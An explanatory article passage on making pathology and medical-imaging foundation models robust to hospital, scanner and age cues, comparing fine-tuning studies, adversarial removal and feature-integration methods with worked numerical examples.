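Training raises the probability of the correct candidate. With two candidates and similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the more similar one gets a probability of about 0.95. All the candidates share the same stain and scanner, so recognising either doesn't help find the match, and the network has to use the tissue. Training changes only small components added to the network, which have less than 5% as many weights as the original network.

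In a separate study, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, applied another procedure to ten pathology models. The average PathoROB index, which compares how strongly features encode biology and hospital, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Five models appear in both studies:

| Model | Index before | After Filiot and colleagues' procedure | After SPECTRA |
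|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The gains extend to medical centres that supplied no data for the fine-tuning. On Filiot and colleagues' Camelyon images, which come from five such centres, Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.02 to 0.70. An older model, Phikon, reached only 0.24, so the hospital still influenced its features far more than the biology did.

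Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, which releases two of the improved models. Their preprint doesn't explain the procedure, so other researchers can't repeat it. SPECTRA's developers have published their code, and their similar results make the reported gains more credible. But they used the PathoROB index to choose which version of each network to keep, so their scores on it are probably somewhat inflated.

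### What the more robust features lose

Filiot and colleagues report a 43% improvement in performance with no trade-off. That figure matches the average fall in each model's total rank across three sets of tests when they ranked the original and fine-tuned versions together. The scores themselves changed much less. The average score on tasks that classify whole slides rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

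Some models also lost accuracy on particular tasks. The linear-probe score on patch classification fell from 83.5 to 82.4 for H0-mini, one of the smaller models, and from 86.3 to 85.5 for UNI2-h. SPECTRA improved every model's average results on whole slides and gene activity, but it worsened calibration for several. A hospital that relies on the predicted probabilities would have to recheck them after such a change, even if the AUC had risen.

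These drawbacks are small compared with the gain in the index. But the index measures what the model encodes, so a higher value doesn't prove that a diagnostic head relies less on hospital information.

### Training against a hospital classifier

Without matched images, researchers can use hospital labels to remove the cue. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small network to frozen pathology models and connected it to a disease classifier and a hospital classifier. Training passes the disease classifier's corrections to the small network unchanged but multiplies the hospital classifier's corrections by −0.5, so the small network learns features that help to identify the disease and make the hospital harder to identify. Brown and colleagues used the same kind of reversed correction to vary how strongly a model encodes age.

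Zhang tested this on slides of two types of breast cancer from four hospitals. With UNI, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, and the AUC for the disease fell from 0.98 to 0.96. With Phikon-v2, the hospital AUC fell less, from 0.99 to 0.76, and the disease AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.94.

Zhang's study design limited how much performance fell when information was removed. Zhang balanced diseases and hospitals and included only white women aged 60 to 79, which weakened the link between the hospital and the patients' traits. Zhang also kept only patches that another model, CONCH, had classified correctly with high confidence, so the patches were relatively easy. Removing information could reduce performance more on difficult patches.

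The hospital AUC may also understate how much information remains. If it comes from the classifier used during training, a new classifier might detect traces that this one missed. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a small non-linear network could still recover patients' sex after they applied a different removal method.

All four hospitals contributed to the training, so Zhang's results don't show whether the altered features work better at a new one. Phuntsho and colleagues' review describes a test of this by Vardi and colleagues, who reduced the differences between hospitals' features while fine-tuning UNI to classify lung cancer. Balanced accuracy at hospitals left out of training rose from 81.6% to 83.8%. In another experiment, they also used unlabelled images from the test hospital, and balanced accuracy rose from 78.8% to 84.9%. A hospital that can supply unlabelled images before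 adopting a model may therefore benefit more than one that cannot.

### Adding new features beside the old ones

Researchers can add missing features instead of changing the pretrained ones. *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025) proposes freezing the pretrained network, training a new encoder beside it on the target data, and feeding both sets of features to a new head. Unlike a combination of several pretrained networks, this design can learn features that the target task needs but the source task did not.

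The method guards against negative transfer because the head can give useless frozen features a weight of zero, which leaves the equivalent of a network trained from scratch. With very little target data, however, the head may fit chance patterns in the frozen features, and the new encoder may learn little.

Protection against negative transfer differs from protection against shortcuts. In the earlier example, the feature h = s + 2m mixed a sign of disease, s, with a scanner's mark, m, and the correct score was 3s. If the target data contain both values of the mark in balanced numbers, the new encoder can learn m as a separate feature, so the head can cancel it.

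If m is 0 throughout the target data, both h and the best feature the new encoder could learn equal s there. A head that gives each a weight of 1.5 scores every patient in the target data correctly. But in other data where the mark appears, the score becomes 3s + 3m, and a patient with s = 1 and m = −1 scores 0 instead of 3. The method does as well as training from scratch on the target data, but the model still relies on the mark.

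### When the cue is linked to the disease

Methods that remove a cue work best when the cue is unrelated to the disease. Removing differences between hospitals can also remove real clinical information, a risk that Phuntsho and colleagues call over-alignment. For instance, hospitals may differ in how common a disease is or in how clearly their scans show it.

Suppose 60% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B have a disease, and a method makes the distribution of features identical at both. Any classifier that uses only these features must flag the same share of patients at each hospital, so it can't be right about every patient at both. If it flags 35%, it is wrong for at least 25% of patients at each hospital. Flagging a different share can reduce the errors at one hospital, but the two error rates always add up to at least 50 percentage points.

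The problem is most extreme in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection that includes tissue slides. Each code for a slide's source stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so features that contained no information about the code could contain none about the type of cancer. Zhang avoided this by using only breast cancer slides from the collection.

Age poses a similar problem for the dementia classifier. Suppose half of the people in a dataset have dementia and average 80 years, and the other half are healthy and average 70, with a standard deviation of 5 years in each group. One feature is 2 for everyone with dementia and 0 for everyone else, and has no other link with age. A researcher who wants to remove age fits a straight line to the feature, and the slope is

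covariance / variance of age = (2 × 10 × 0.25) / (10² × 0.25 + 5²) = 0.1 per year

The patients are ten years older on average, so subtracting this line lowers the feature by 1 more in them than in the other group. This removes half of the difference between the groups, even though the feature tracked only the disease.

In this example, the researcher could avoid the loss by fitting the line only to healthy people. The slope would then be zero, and the subtraction would remove nothing. Similarly, the researcher could handle hospital differences by making features alike only among people with the same diagnosis. Sick patients at A would then resemble sick patients at B, but a classifier could still flag more people at A. This could still remove real information if patients at one hospital have more severe disease.

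Matched images avoid most of the problem, because the same piece of tissue has the same disease on every scanner. But if one scanner shows fine detail that another blurs, forcing the features of the two images to agree may teach the network to ignore that detail. Images can't be matched this way for age, because nobody can image the same person at 65 and at 85 with the disease unchanged.

Another reply is to leave age out of the image score and add it back separately, by applying the earlier correction for disease frequency at each age. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of age-matched patients and healthy people gives someone a probability of 0.8. If 2% of 65-year-olds at the clinic have dementia, the corrected probability at that age is about 8%. If 30% of 85-year-olds there have it, the same score corresponds to about 63%. This makes the use of age explicit and bases it on the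 clinic's own figures, but it assumes that dementia is equally visible in scans at both ages.
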